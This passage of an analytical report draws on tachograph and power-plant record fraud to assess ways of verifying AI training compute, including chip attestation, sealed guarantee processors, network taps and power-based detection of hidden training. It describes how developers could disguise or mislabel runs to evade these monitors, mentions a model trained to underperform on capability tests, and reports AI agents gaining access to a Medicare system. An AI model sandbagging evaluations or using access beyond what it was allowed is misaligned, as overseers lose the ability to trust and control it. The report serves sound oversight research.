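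A driver has less power to refuse than Berkshire's plant manager did. *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* (de Jong, 2008) describes a Dutch driver who faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet to exceed his working hours. His union made the case public and suggested that the practice was common, but almost all the officials interviewed for the article thought the union was exaggerating.

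Ten years later, ILT said employers regularly took part in a more sophisticated kind of fraud. It found that the truck's owner almost always agreed to have a manipulated tachograph installed, and that the driver usually switched the manipulation on, willingly or under pressure. Roadside inspectors meet only the driver. ILT had examined five manipulated tachographs that the owner had bought from an Eastern European company. An approved workshop had fitted them and had not reported the manipulation to the vehicle authority, as it should have. Dutch law had no penalty for possessing a manipulated tachograph, which made it hard to pursue suppliers and installers.

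trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes a 2026 case in which Spanish police reported both a truck driver and the haulage company's manager for suspected forgery. Officers near Santiago had stopped the truck, whose tachograph was recording rest though they had just seen it moving. They found a magnet near the gearbox, and an authorised workshop confirmed its effect. These were allegations, and the article doesn't say what evidence the police had against the manager.

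That evidence matters because Spain does not automatically hold a company's owner criminally liable when a driver uses a magnet. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, falsifying tachograph data has counted as forging an official document, which carries six months to three years in prison. But to imprison the owner, prosecutors have to prove that he took part in the falsification, ordered it or knowingly allowed it. Prosecutors have met this kind of burden in Italy, where a haulier who forced drivers to use magnets received a prison sentence of a little over 13 months.

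At Berkshire, investigators had written notes and staff who would testify. In a haulage firm with five trucks, the manager may give the order in a conversation that nobody else hears. Penalising the company is easier, because a regulator can hold it responsible for a false record without proving who gave the order. FERC similarly held Berkshire responsible for the acts of its agents and their employees, none of whom worked directly for Berkshire.

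### When tampering pays

If an operator cares only about money, tampering pays when

gain − cost of tampering > chance of detection × penalty.

ILT inspector Edwin Schoonus, quoted by trans.info, puts the cost of manipulating a tachograph at around €3,000 and says that the transport company earns much more than that. He doesn't say how much more. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the gain is €20,000 a year and that the chance of detection in that year is 2%. To deter the company, the penalty would have to exceed

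(€20,000 − €3,000) ÷ 0.02 = €850,000.

In the second year, the company already has the device, so the required penalty rises to €1 million.

Actual fines are far lower. trans.info (2021) reports that ILT fined one haulier €10,376 for a manipulated tachograph and made it pay for a new one. A second trans.info article (2021) reports that in another case that spring, the company paid almost the same amount and its two drivers paid €1,500 each. The conclusion hardly depends on the invented gain of €20,000. With a 2% chance of detection, a fine of €10,376 costs the company an average of €208 a year, so tampering is profitable if it brings in more than that after costs. Even at 20%, the average would be only about €2,075.

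In 2018, ILT reached a similar conclusion without a formula, warning that penalties were out of proportion to the profits and that the chance of being caught was low. It said it could no longer guarantee proper enforcement of the driving-hours rules, and estimated that tachograph fraud did €700–800 million of damage to Dutch society a year.

The grid fraud at Berkshire allows a similar calculation with real figures. FERC made the company return about $1.01 million in payments for hours or days when the plant had misreported its availability, and the civil penalties added $2.03 million. A company that expected the same treatment would gain $1.01 million if nobody noticed and have to pay $3.04 million if somebody did. It would break even if the chance of detection was

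$1.01 million ÷ $3.04 million ≈ 33%.

The criminal fines lower this threshold, and the money the plant saved by postponing repairs raises it. A penalty of a few times the gain deters only an operator that expects regulators to catch it fairly often.

### What the formula leaves out

A convicted company may lose much more than the fine. If it expected a conviction to cost it €300,000 in lost contracts, the fine in the tachograph example would need to exceed only €550,000. Smaller fines may therefore be enough to deter companies with a reputation to protect. But customers leave only if they mind the fraud, and some of a haulier's customers may like the faster deliveries. Berkshire sold its power through a regional market, where buyers had little reason to care which plant had produced it.

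A regulator can also threaten to withdraw an operator's licence, which could put a haulier out of business. The threat is less convincing against an operator that the public depends on. ISO New England was paying Berkshire to be ready at short notice to avoid blackouts, so closing the plant would have created the problem those payments were meant to prevent.

The effect of a large fine is also limited by what the offender can pay. A haulier with one truck and €100,000 in assets can't pay €850,000, so it loses no more from that fine than from one of €100,000. Its owner may be able to start another company. If authorities collect only half of what they impose, the penalty must double to have the same effect.

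Appeals can delay payment for years. In January 2019 ILT inspected the Dutch haulier De Rooy and found that its tachograph records were incomplete. trans.info (2026) reports that the country's highest administrative court upheld a €66,400 fine in February 2026. If a company can postpone payment for those seven years, it pays about 29% less in today's money, assuming 5% annual interest. More encouragingly, ILT could fine De Rooy for failing to produce the records, just as American companies can be charged for missing emissions data. It did not have to prove that any driver had exceeded his hours.

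The formula also treats the company as a single person. A manager may get a bonus for keeping the plant running while the shareholders pay the fine, perhaps after he has left. Even a small risk of prison may then deter him more than a large corporate penalty. A technician who refuses the order could lose his job this week, while one who obeys runs a small risk of probation several years from now. Heavier sentences for technicians would give them more reason to refuse, but the person who profits from the order could look for someone more compliant.

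### More fines, less fraud?

Until March 2018, roadside examiners from Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) could fine drivers only for offences that day or for ongoing ones, such as manipulating tachograph records, according to the agency's *Drivers’ hours*. For older offences they had to go to court, and DVSA (2019) says it was difficult and expensive to get foreign drivers to attend. Examiners can now fine drivers up to £300 for each of up to five offences in the previous 28 days, a maximum of £1,500 in one stop. They can also immobilise a foreign driver's truck if he doesn't pay immediately. In Transport Operator's *DVSA claims success for drivers’ hours enforcement boost* (2019), the agency says its data vindicate the change.

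The number of fines is a poor measure of success, because it would have risen even if drivers had not changed their behaviour. Suppose a driver breaks the rules on one day in seven. Under the old powers, examiners who stopped him on random days would find a finable offence about once in every seven stops. Under the new powers, they could fine him at every stop for each offence in the last 28 days, or about four. That is 28 times as many fines with no change in his driving. Even a tenfold national increase could therefore come entirely from the new powers.

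The change should still have some effect on drivers. An offence on Monday can now lead to a fine at any check in the next four weeks, and a foreign driver can no longer count on avoiding court. But examiners find these offences by reading the tachograph, so the change also gives drivers more reason to falsify it. A successful forgery could save a driver £1,500. The penalty for tampering therefore has to be well above the penalty for the offences it conceals, which was historically not the case for Chinese power plants.

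To find out whether enforcement reduces fraud, researchers need a measure other than the number of penalties. The audit experiment in Gujarat measured the factories' pollution, which fell after their audits became more accurate. At Berkshire, the owner dismissed several employees and overhauled the plant's equipment after discovering the possible environmental violations. Exposure can therefore change a company's behaviour, but we can't tell from this case whether other plants stopped cheating.

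### Employees who report tampering

Employees can see tampering that inspectors miss, and the operator usually needs several of them to carry it out. Suppose five people know about a manipulated tachograph and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

The penalty needed to deter the company in the earlier example would then fall from €850,000 to about €75,000, even if inspectors never found anything themselves.

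In practice, the chances are not independent. Employees of the same company share a fear of losing their jobs, and a manager can choose whom to involve. At Berkshire, the tampering involved at least the general manager, Baker and Paterson, yet it continued for more than two years. The plant manager who objected to the other fraud reported it to his superiors, who had the least interest in acting on it.

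American law gives such employees some protection. The Clean Air Act forbids employers from punishing workers who report violations, but gives workers only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects truck drivers who refuse to break federal safety rules and gives them 180 days. In 2019, eleven years after the Dutch driver's union publicised his case, the European Union adopted a whistleblower directive covering transport safety and environmental protection. A driver can still find it hard to prove why his employer stopped giving him work.

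Rewards could make up for some of that risk. The Clean Air Act lets EPA pay up to $10,000 for information that leads to a conviction or a civil penalty, which is probably less than a technician would lose in a few months without work. A reward of 10% of the total the companies paid in the Berkshire case would have been about $860,000. Rewards that large might attract false accusations or tempt an employee to wait while the penalty grew, so the regulator would have to check each report and could pay less to employees who delayed.

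A regulator can also reward a company for coming forward. Wood Group's employees carried out the tampering, but because the company led the disclosure and cooperated, it got a civil settlement, while Berkshire Power and PPMS pleaded guilty to felonies. Other contractors can see that reporting a client may be safer than protecting it, but they can also see the commercial risk, because Berkshire ended Wood Group's contract after the scheme was over.

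## Designing a recorder for AI training compute

A developer that trains on its own chips could order its staff to falsify the record, as the general manager at Berkshire Power did. Proposals for recording AI training differ mainly in how much of the developer's equipment the verifier has to trust. Some put the recorder on the AI chip, while others put it in a sealed box beside the chip, on the cables between chips, or on the power supply.

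*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two tasks. The verifier has to check that the declared training runs happened as the developer described them, and that nobody used a large number of chips for anything else. The second task includes searching for undeclared data centres, which a recorder inside a known data centre can't do. Within a known data centre, the second task is compute accounting.

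### How small a gap could hide a training run

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed on average. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold, like an American one since revoked, relied on figures that developers reported themselves. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be

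10^25 ÷ (3.1 × 10^26) ≈ 3.2%

of this developer's total. If its declared runs accounted for only 96.8% of what the chips did, the rest could be an entire undeclared run.

The developer could hide that run by leaving 3,200 chips off its inventory for the whole period, or by using all 100,000 for just under three undeclared days. It could also add hidden work alongside the declared runs, which would raise the chips' average speed from 40% of the peak to about 41.3%. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they would struggle to notice an increase of 1.3 percentage points, because the share of the peak that a chip achieves depends on the model and the software. Baker and colleagues list estimating that share for a given workload among the field's open research problems.

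The gap shrinks as the developer grows:

| Chips | Total FLOP in 90 days | Share taken by a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 0.32% |

Spreading the same run over a year would also shrink its share, to only 0.8% of the work of 100,000 chips. An American power plant's emissions monitor can read 3% low and still pass its annual test, so an AI recorder of similar accuracy might miss the whole run. The IAEA faces the same difficulty when it accounts for plutonium at Rokkasho.

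For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors calculate each customer's total FLOP from the cloud provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage data. Providers already collect these records, and Ansari rates them as usable today.

### On the chip: saved weights and signed certificates

Shavit's 2023 scheme uses the model's weights as the record, because training changes them. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, occasionally saves a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. Developers split a large model across many chips, so each copy holds only part of the model. The developer also has to keep a transcript of every run, with the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights.

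An inspector then picks chips at random and reads their logs. For each saved piece of the weights, the developer must provide the transcript of the training run that produced it. To protect its secrets, the developer hands over cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, instead of the originals. The two sides then check together that retraining from the transcript would very probably have led to the saved weights. If the developer has no transcript that fits, it has trained something it did not declare.

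The inspector doesn't need to examine many chips. If the hidden run used 3,200 of the 100,000, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them is

(1 − 0.032)^100 ≈ 3.9%.

If the developer instead used every chip for 2.9 days, and each chip saved its weights once a week at a random time, about 41% of the chips would hold evidence. Inspecting ten chips would then catch the developer more than 99% of the time. Both figures depend on the developer being unable to alter the firmware or the log, and on the chips being on the inspector's list. For this reason, Shavit also wants governments to track chips from the factory.

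The scheme can support rules on content, because the transcript includes the training data. A dishonest developer might therefore try to construct a false transcript that still leads to the right weights. Shavit wants the check to rule this out, which would need a new version of an existing technique called proof of learning. Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that recognising code and data designed to deceive a partial rerun was still an open problem. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design with open problems for other researchers to solve.

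A chip could also sign a certificate of the work it has done. This extends attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, its configuration or the software it runs. The chip would sign with a private key stored inside it, and the inspector would check the signature and compare the certificate with the developer's declaration. Some of the necessary parts are already common. Secure boot lets a device start only with firmware its manufacturer has signed, and confidential computing encrypts data while a chip works on it.

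The difficulty is determining what the signed program does. A certificate could correctly identify a program as the one the developer declared, even if the developer had disguised what part of it does. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. They also worry about untrusted suppliers, since a government may suspect that a rival's chipmaker has built in a secret way around the certificate. The developer also has custody of the chips and could attack them physically. Petrie and Aarne (2025) acknowledge in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that firmware protected by secure boot is not completely resistant to such attacks.

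To enforce a simple limit on quantity, the chip could count its own operations. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were meant for debugging and people can reach them through the firmware. Another proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would use up an allowance as the chip worked. At no more than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, so size is not the obstacle. Ansari cites an assessment that no working prototype exists, and an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres.

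### Beside the chip: a guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called a FlexHEG, which would put the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions that pass between them. The IAEA protects some of its sensors in a similar way.

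The guarantee processors in a data centre would exchange signed messages and combine their records. For example, they could certify that a training run had used fewer than a set number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The inspector would check the certificate instead of reading the developer's code. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so rival governments can examine it for hidden functions.

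If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase the keys it uses to sign certificates. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne argue that a verifier who only wants to check past conduct doesn't need the fuses, because signs of tampering will deter a developer that wants to appear compliant. But such signs won't deter a government that is willing to openly break a promise about its future conduct, as North Korea was.

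A recorder that erases its keys automatically when its enclosure detects tampering will also erase them on a false alarm. If 1% of the units failed in a year, roughly the rate at which static electricity destroys tachograph cards, a developer with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 accidental failures and could hide some deliberate ones among them. A charge for missing records, like the one American power plants face, would reduce the temptation to do so.

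The system's value also depends on who controls its rules. Control could range from the chip's owner deciding alone to several governments having to agree. The guarantee processor could require an update every three months and stop the chip if none arrived. Whoever approved the updates could then shut down a developer's data centre by withholding one, so governments would have to agree on those powers before they bought the chips.

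A guarantee processor can see what enters and leaves the AI chip but only some of what happens inside. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it directly in the path of the data, possibly by replacing the network card, so that it doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. A unit added to an existing chip could be easier to disconnect, and it might have to read the chip's memory through components that a sophisticated attacker could rig to return false data. Even a perfect view of the computation would not be enough to enforce every rule on content, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

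FlexHEG is still a proposal, though Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power. They wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because much of the hardware for later AI development may already be in place by 2030. Their own estimates suggest that a version built into the chip would come too late. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to their designs, and older chips would stay useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work began in January 2027, the transition would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding units to existing chips would be faster but less secure.

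### On the network: recorded traffic and recomputation

A large training run needs many chips to exchange data constantly, because no single chip can hold the model or do all the work. A tap on the cables between the chips could record this traffic. Both the developer and the verifier would examine the device before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic. The gateway only collects evidence, so the verifier has to determine separately whether the traffic matches the work the developer declared.

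An inspector could check the developer's declared work by running part of it again. If the gateway records traffic in short segments, the inspector can pick some at random and repeat those steps, using the developer's declared program and data, on a small cluster that both sides can guard. If the results match the recording, the declared work took place. If hidden training produced 3.2% of the segments, 150 random reruns would miss all of it less than 1% of the time.

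The comparison has to allow for small differences because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different rounding errors, which may grow as training continues. The inspector needs a tolerance wide enough for honestly reported runs to pass, but narrow enough to keep a developer from hiding changes within it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for a smaller problem, in which a customer pays a company to fine-tune (adjust) a model that has already been trained. The company stores hashes of its intermediate results as it works, and the customer can later ask for a check of one block of the computation. The system compares the stored data with the hashes, reruns the block in a protected part of a processor, and compares the results. The hashes stop the company from rewriting the record after it learns which block the customer has picked.

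Recomputation can confirm what the developer declared, including which data it used, but a tap on the internal network will not record work that stays inside one chip or server. A developer might hide many small jobs this way, though probably not one very large run. A tap on the building's outside connection would be much less useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the chips synchronise their work over the internal network, while outside traffic is modest and a developer can conceal it.

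An internal tap is also intrusive, because it may record the model's weights and the developer's data. Baker and colleagues see taps as a way to monitor chips that have no trustworthy security features. But the strongest versions need new hardware close to the chips, and researchers don't yet know how to prove from the recorded traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. Network taps are therefore still at the research stage as treaty recorders, although ordinary network monitoring is common.

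### Outside the chip: recognising training from its power use

A verifier could measure how much electricity the developer's computers use, without needing access to the computers themselves. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model produces an output, a backward pass, which calculates how to correct it, and an update to the model's weights. Answering users, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training and inference use power in different patterns.

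Several teams tested in 2026 whether a monitor can recognise these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and trained a detector to distinguish AI training from all other work. They then spent five rounds devising disguises for training and improving the detector. For each of 20 types of disguise, they also tested a detector trained without examples of that type.

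Those readings come from the developer's own machine, so software the developer controls could replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the hardware prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, then added 680 recordings of disguised training. They tested the basic detector's accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

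Both of these detectors learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looked like on one H200 and flagged anything different, so the verifier didn't need to predict every disguise. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings and hid short episodes of training among declared inference. In his main test, the monitor raised an alarm after a median of three seconds.

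In a fourth study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a computer simulation to test metering the power supply of a whole data centre. They looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In the simulation, an ordinary meter that took two readings a second was fast enough to detect this pattern.

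| Study | Measurement | Without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
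| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day |

The tests differed, so the rows can't be read as a ranking. Kimpson did not test the disguise that was hardest to detect in the first two studies, which mixes small adjustments to a model with a lot of ordinary inference. The disguises he did test didn't adapt to his detector. In Rahman and Tajdari's worst case, the evader could study an earlier version of the detector, and some methods then escaped that version up to 94% of the time. Their detector did much better across several chips at once, recognising at least 99.6% of disguised training. That is encouraging for large runs, though no group had more than eight chips.

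Disguises also make training less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, they slowed training by between 28% and 69%. In the data-centre study, small-scale experiments suggested that the most effective disguise would require 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model. A developer that needed 10^25 FLOP for an undisguised run might then need at least 1.9 × 10^25, which would roughly double the gap in its account.

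False alarms are a serious problem at full scale. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training. If 100,000 chips were doing permitted inference and the verifier checked each once, it would flag about 3,000 of them, nearly as many as a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. His estimate is uncertain because he tested declared inference for only 29 minutes and the rest of the 8.8 hours was idle time. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving strangely together, but nobody in these studies tested that on a real data centre.

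An alarm doesn't prove a violation either. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Inspectors would have to ask what happened, as the IAEA does when it finds a broken seal.

Another weakness of Kimpson's method is that the verifier has to record permitted work on the developer's own chips. If the developer secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. In one test, training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed the hidden training that most resembled declared work. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test with a known example of training would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors would need to control what the chips did during the reference recording.

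The data-centre study assumes that one large training run uses 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. When Kimpson and colleagues mixed the run with other work to hide it, they never reduced its share below 20%. At the developer with 100,000 chips, a run using a fifth of the computing would reach about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, six times the European threshold. A run using 3.2% of the computing would produce a much weaker signal, and the simulation treats small training runs that together use 5% of the power as normal background. The meter would still make it risky to use the whole data centre for three days, so the developer would have to spread the hidden run out. The developer might also install enough batteries to smooth the power supply, which the study did not model.

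### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

Recognising that a chip is training a model is easier than measuring how much computation it has done. Dividing the chip's total energy use by the energy per operation gives only an estimate, because the energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power meter would fail to rule out.

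For the calculation, they assumed the meter was perfect and the declared work really took place. Declared operations on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The verifier can't accuse a developer of cheating if the developer's energy use is consistent with the higher figure. A developer whose declared work needed only the lower amount could use the difference for hidden work, which might take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation with 8-bit numbers. The developer could also exploit a 41.2-watt uncertainty in the power the chip uses for purposes other than computing.

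Let h be the declared work as a share of the chip's peak 16-bit capacity, which is 312 × 10^12 operations a second. The energy available for hidden work limits it to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

The chip also needs free time for that work. An A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the limit from free time is

2 × (1 − h).

The developer could hide at most the smaller of these two numbers. When declared work takes up 40% of capacity, the energy limit is about 1.11 and the time limit is 1.20, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to about 111% of what the chip could have done at its 16-bit peak. The worst case is 116%, when declared work takes up 42% of capacity.

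These are upper limits, because a real chip may not be able to combine all the conditions that favour cheating. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid at least 41% of capacity. If the hidden work had to use 16-bit numbers and the declared work took up 40% of the chip's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work would be about 75% of capacity. Only 60% would be free, so the power meter would not rule out any hidden work that a clock could not also rule out.

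Better information narrows the range. In the most restricted case, in which the verifier could repeat the declared work under known operating conditions, the hidden share fell to 5.9% of peak capacity. That may look close to the 3.2% in the compute account, but the percentages have different bases. The 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at peak speed, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is only 1.3% of their capacity. A gap of 5.9% would allow

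0.059 × 7.8 × 10^26 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 operations,

enough for four runs at the threshold. The comparison is approximate, because these 100,000 chips are not A100s and newer ones may vary less. The error is nevertheless large enough that a verifier shouldn't rely on electricity to account for the last few per cent.

The meter's accuracy also matters. Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in the chip's built-in power readings when they estimated the 41.2 watts. If a verifier's total was 5% too low, the missing amount would be larger than the 3.2% it was looking for. A better meter could reduce that error, but it would not measure how much energy each operation had used.

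Power readings would be more useful combined with other records. A current probe on each chip could flag work that didn't look like what the developer had declared, and recomputation could check the declared runs. A developer trying to evade both checks would have to make its hidden work resemble permitted work and keep it within the energy that the declared runs could plausibly have used. That should leave less room for hidden work than either check does alone, but how much less is an open question.

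### What a verifier could install now

Ansari rated several of these mechanisms in April 2026:

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Usable now |
| Recognising training from usage data | Usable with cooperative operators; needs engineering against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Usable to find large computing loads; needs engineering to identify AI |
| Operation counters on the chip | Needs research and development |

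At the time, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for recognising training from power use. The later studies report some, but only for single chips and a simulated data centre. Ansari also concludes that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Baker and colleagues expect that states can probably get around the technical recorders until researchers make substantial progress.

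Power monitoring is the easiest method to install, but it reveals the least. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, a load whose size doesn't distinguish them from other large users. A developer can also generate its own power, which the utility's records would miss. A verifier would do better to put its own meter inside a known data centre and compare the readings with an inventory of chips and a list of declared runs. If the simulations are right, it would have a good chance of detecting an undeclared run that used a fifth of the AI equipment's power, but there is no comparable evidence that it could detect one that used 3%.

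## What these cases predict for AI developers that own their compute

As of early December 2026, no American or European law requires AI developers to install recorders on their training hardware. Governments mostly rely on developers to report on themselves, with some help from outside evaluators the developers choose. Experience with recorders in trucks, power plants and nuclear facilities suggests how developers might respond if a government required them.

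### What binds developers in late 2026

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Document training compute; above 10^25 FLOP, also assess risks and report serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them |
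| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's audit requirement | From 2028 | Undergo independent audits |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Maintain internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee |

The European Union has the broadest powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute or find unreported runs. The state laws do not provide one either. An auditor in Illinois could ask how much computation a run had used, but would have no separate instrument to check the answer.

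The White House accord is a single page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and establishes no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The six companies that signed it can therefore choose who examines them, as factories in Gujarat could before the audit experiment.

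Most of what changed in October and November was voluntary or only proposed. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive. Neither version, as summarised so far, would require a recorder on training hardware.

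The changes that deal most directly with hardware concern exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the U.S. Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia also announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. A location check could help a verifier count chips, but not find out what they compute.

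### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) gained access to a system at Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and at least ten days after learning of it.

This was not a breach of a training rule, so it is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would falsify a record of its training. But it shows how long a government may wait when it relies on the company for information. In 72 days, the developer from the last section, with 100,000 chips, could complete 24 training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

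A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not speed up the discovery, and it may give the company a reason to look less carefully. A recorder that sent its data straight to the regulator would avoid this problem, but only for things it could measure.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might help. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, when it was too late to see problems that had arisen during training or internal use.

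On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models. METR will publish its results. OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The four organisations' published tasks do not include checking that declared runs account for all of OpenAI's chips.

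OpenAI's terms are narrower than the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

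These evaluators know far more about AI than a typical factory auditor knows about the factory. But their access depends on the company they are assessing, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this dependence matters even when auditors are competent. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which is a useful protection because readers can at least learn what Apollo could not examine.

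### Most evasion will be undeclared or mislabelled work

About 70% of the British tachograph convictions were for procedural fraud, in which the device worked properly. A developer could cheat in a similar way by training one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declaring the work as four unrelated experiments of 7.5 × 10^24 each. The record would contain every chip-hour and the total would be right, but each declared run would be below the European threshold.

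A developer may also get around a threshold without lying. Ansari describes a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model is even harder to track, because it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 chips could do in about 42 minutes.

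This is probably the safest of the six predictions, because mislabelling a run is easy, leaves the equipment intact, and can be presented as an honest disagreement about where one run ends and another begins. The mine owners and Boulton and Watt had a similar disagreement about what counted as a stroke. But convictions don't fully represent the cheating that went on, and a large undeclared training run would need more accomplices than driving on a borrowed driver card.

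### Attacks will target the data before a chip signs it

After manufacturers encrypted the tachograph's signal, cheats used magnets and gearbox simulators to feed the sensor false input. A developer would likewise have little reason to attack a chip's signature if it could give the chip misleading work to sign. For example, it could label a forbidden dataset as a permitted one.

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by considering the resources of different adversaries. A company trying to avoid its reporting duties would mostly exploit weak firmware or rearrange its work to fool a classifier. A government could take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. A more serious danger is that a government could compromise the chip's design or the factory, which would put the same hidden weakness into a whole production run.

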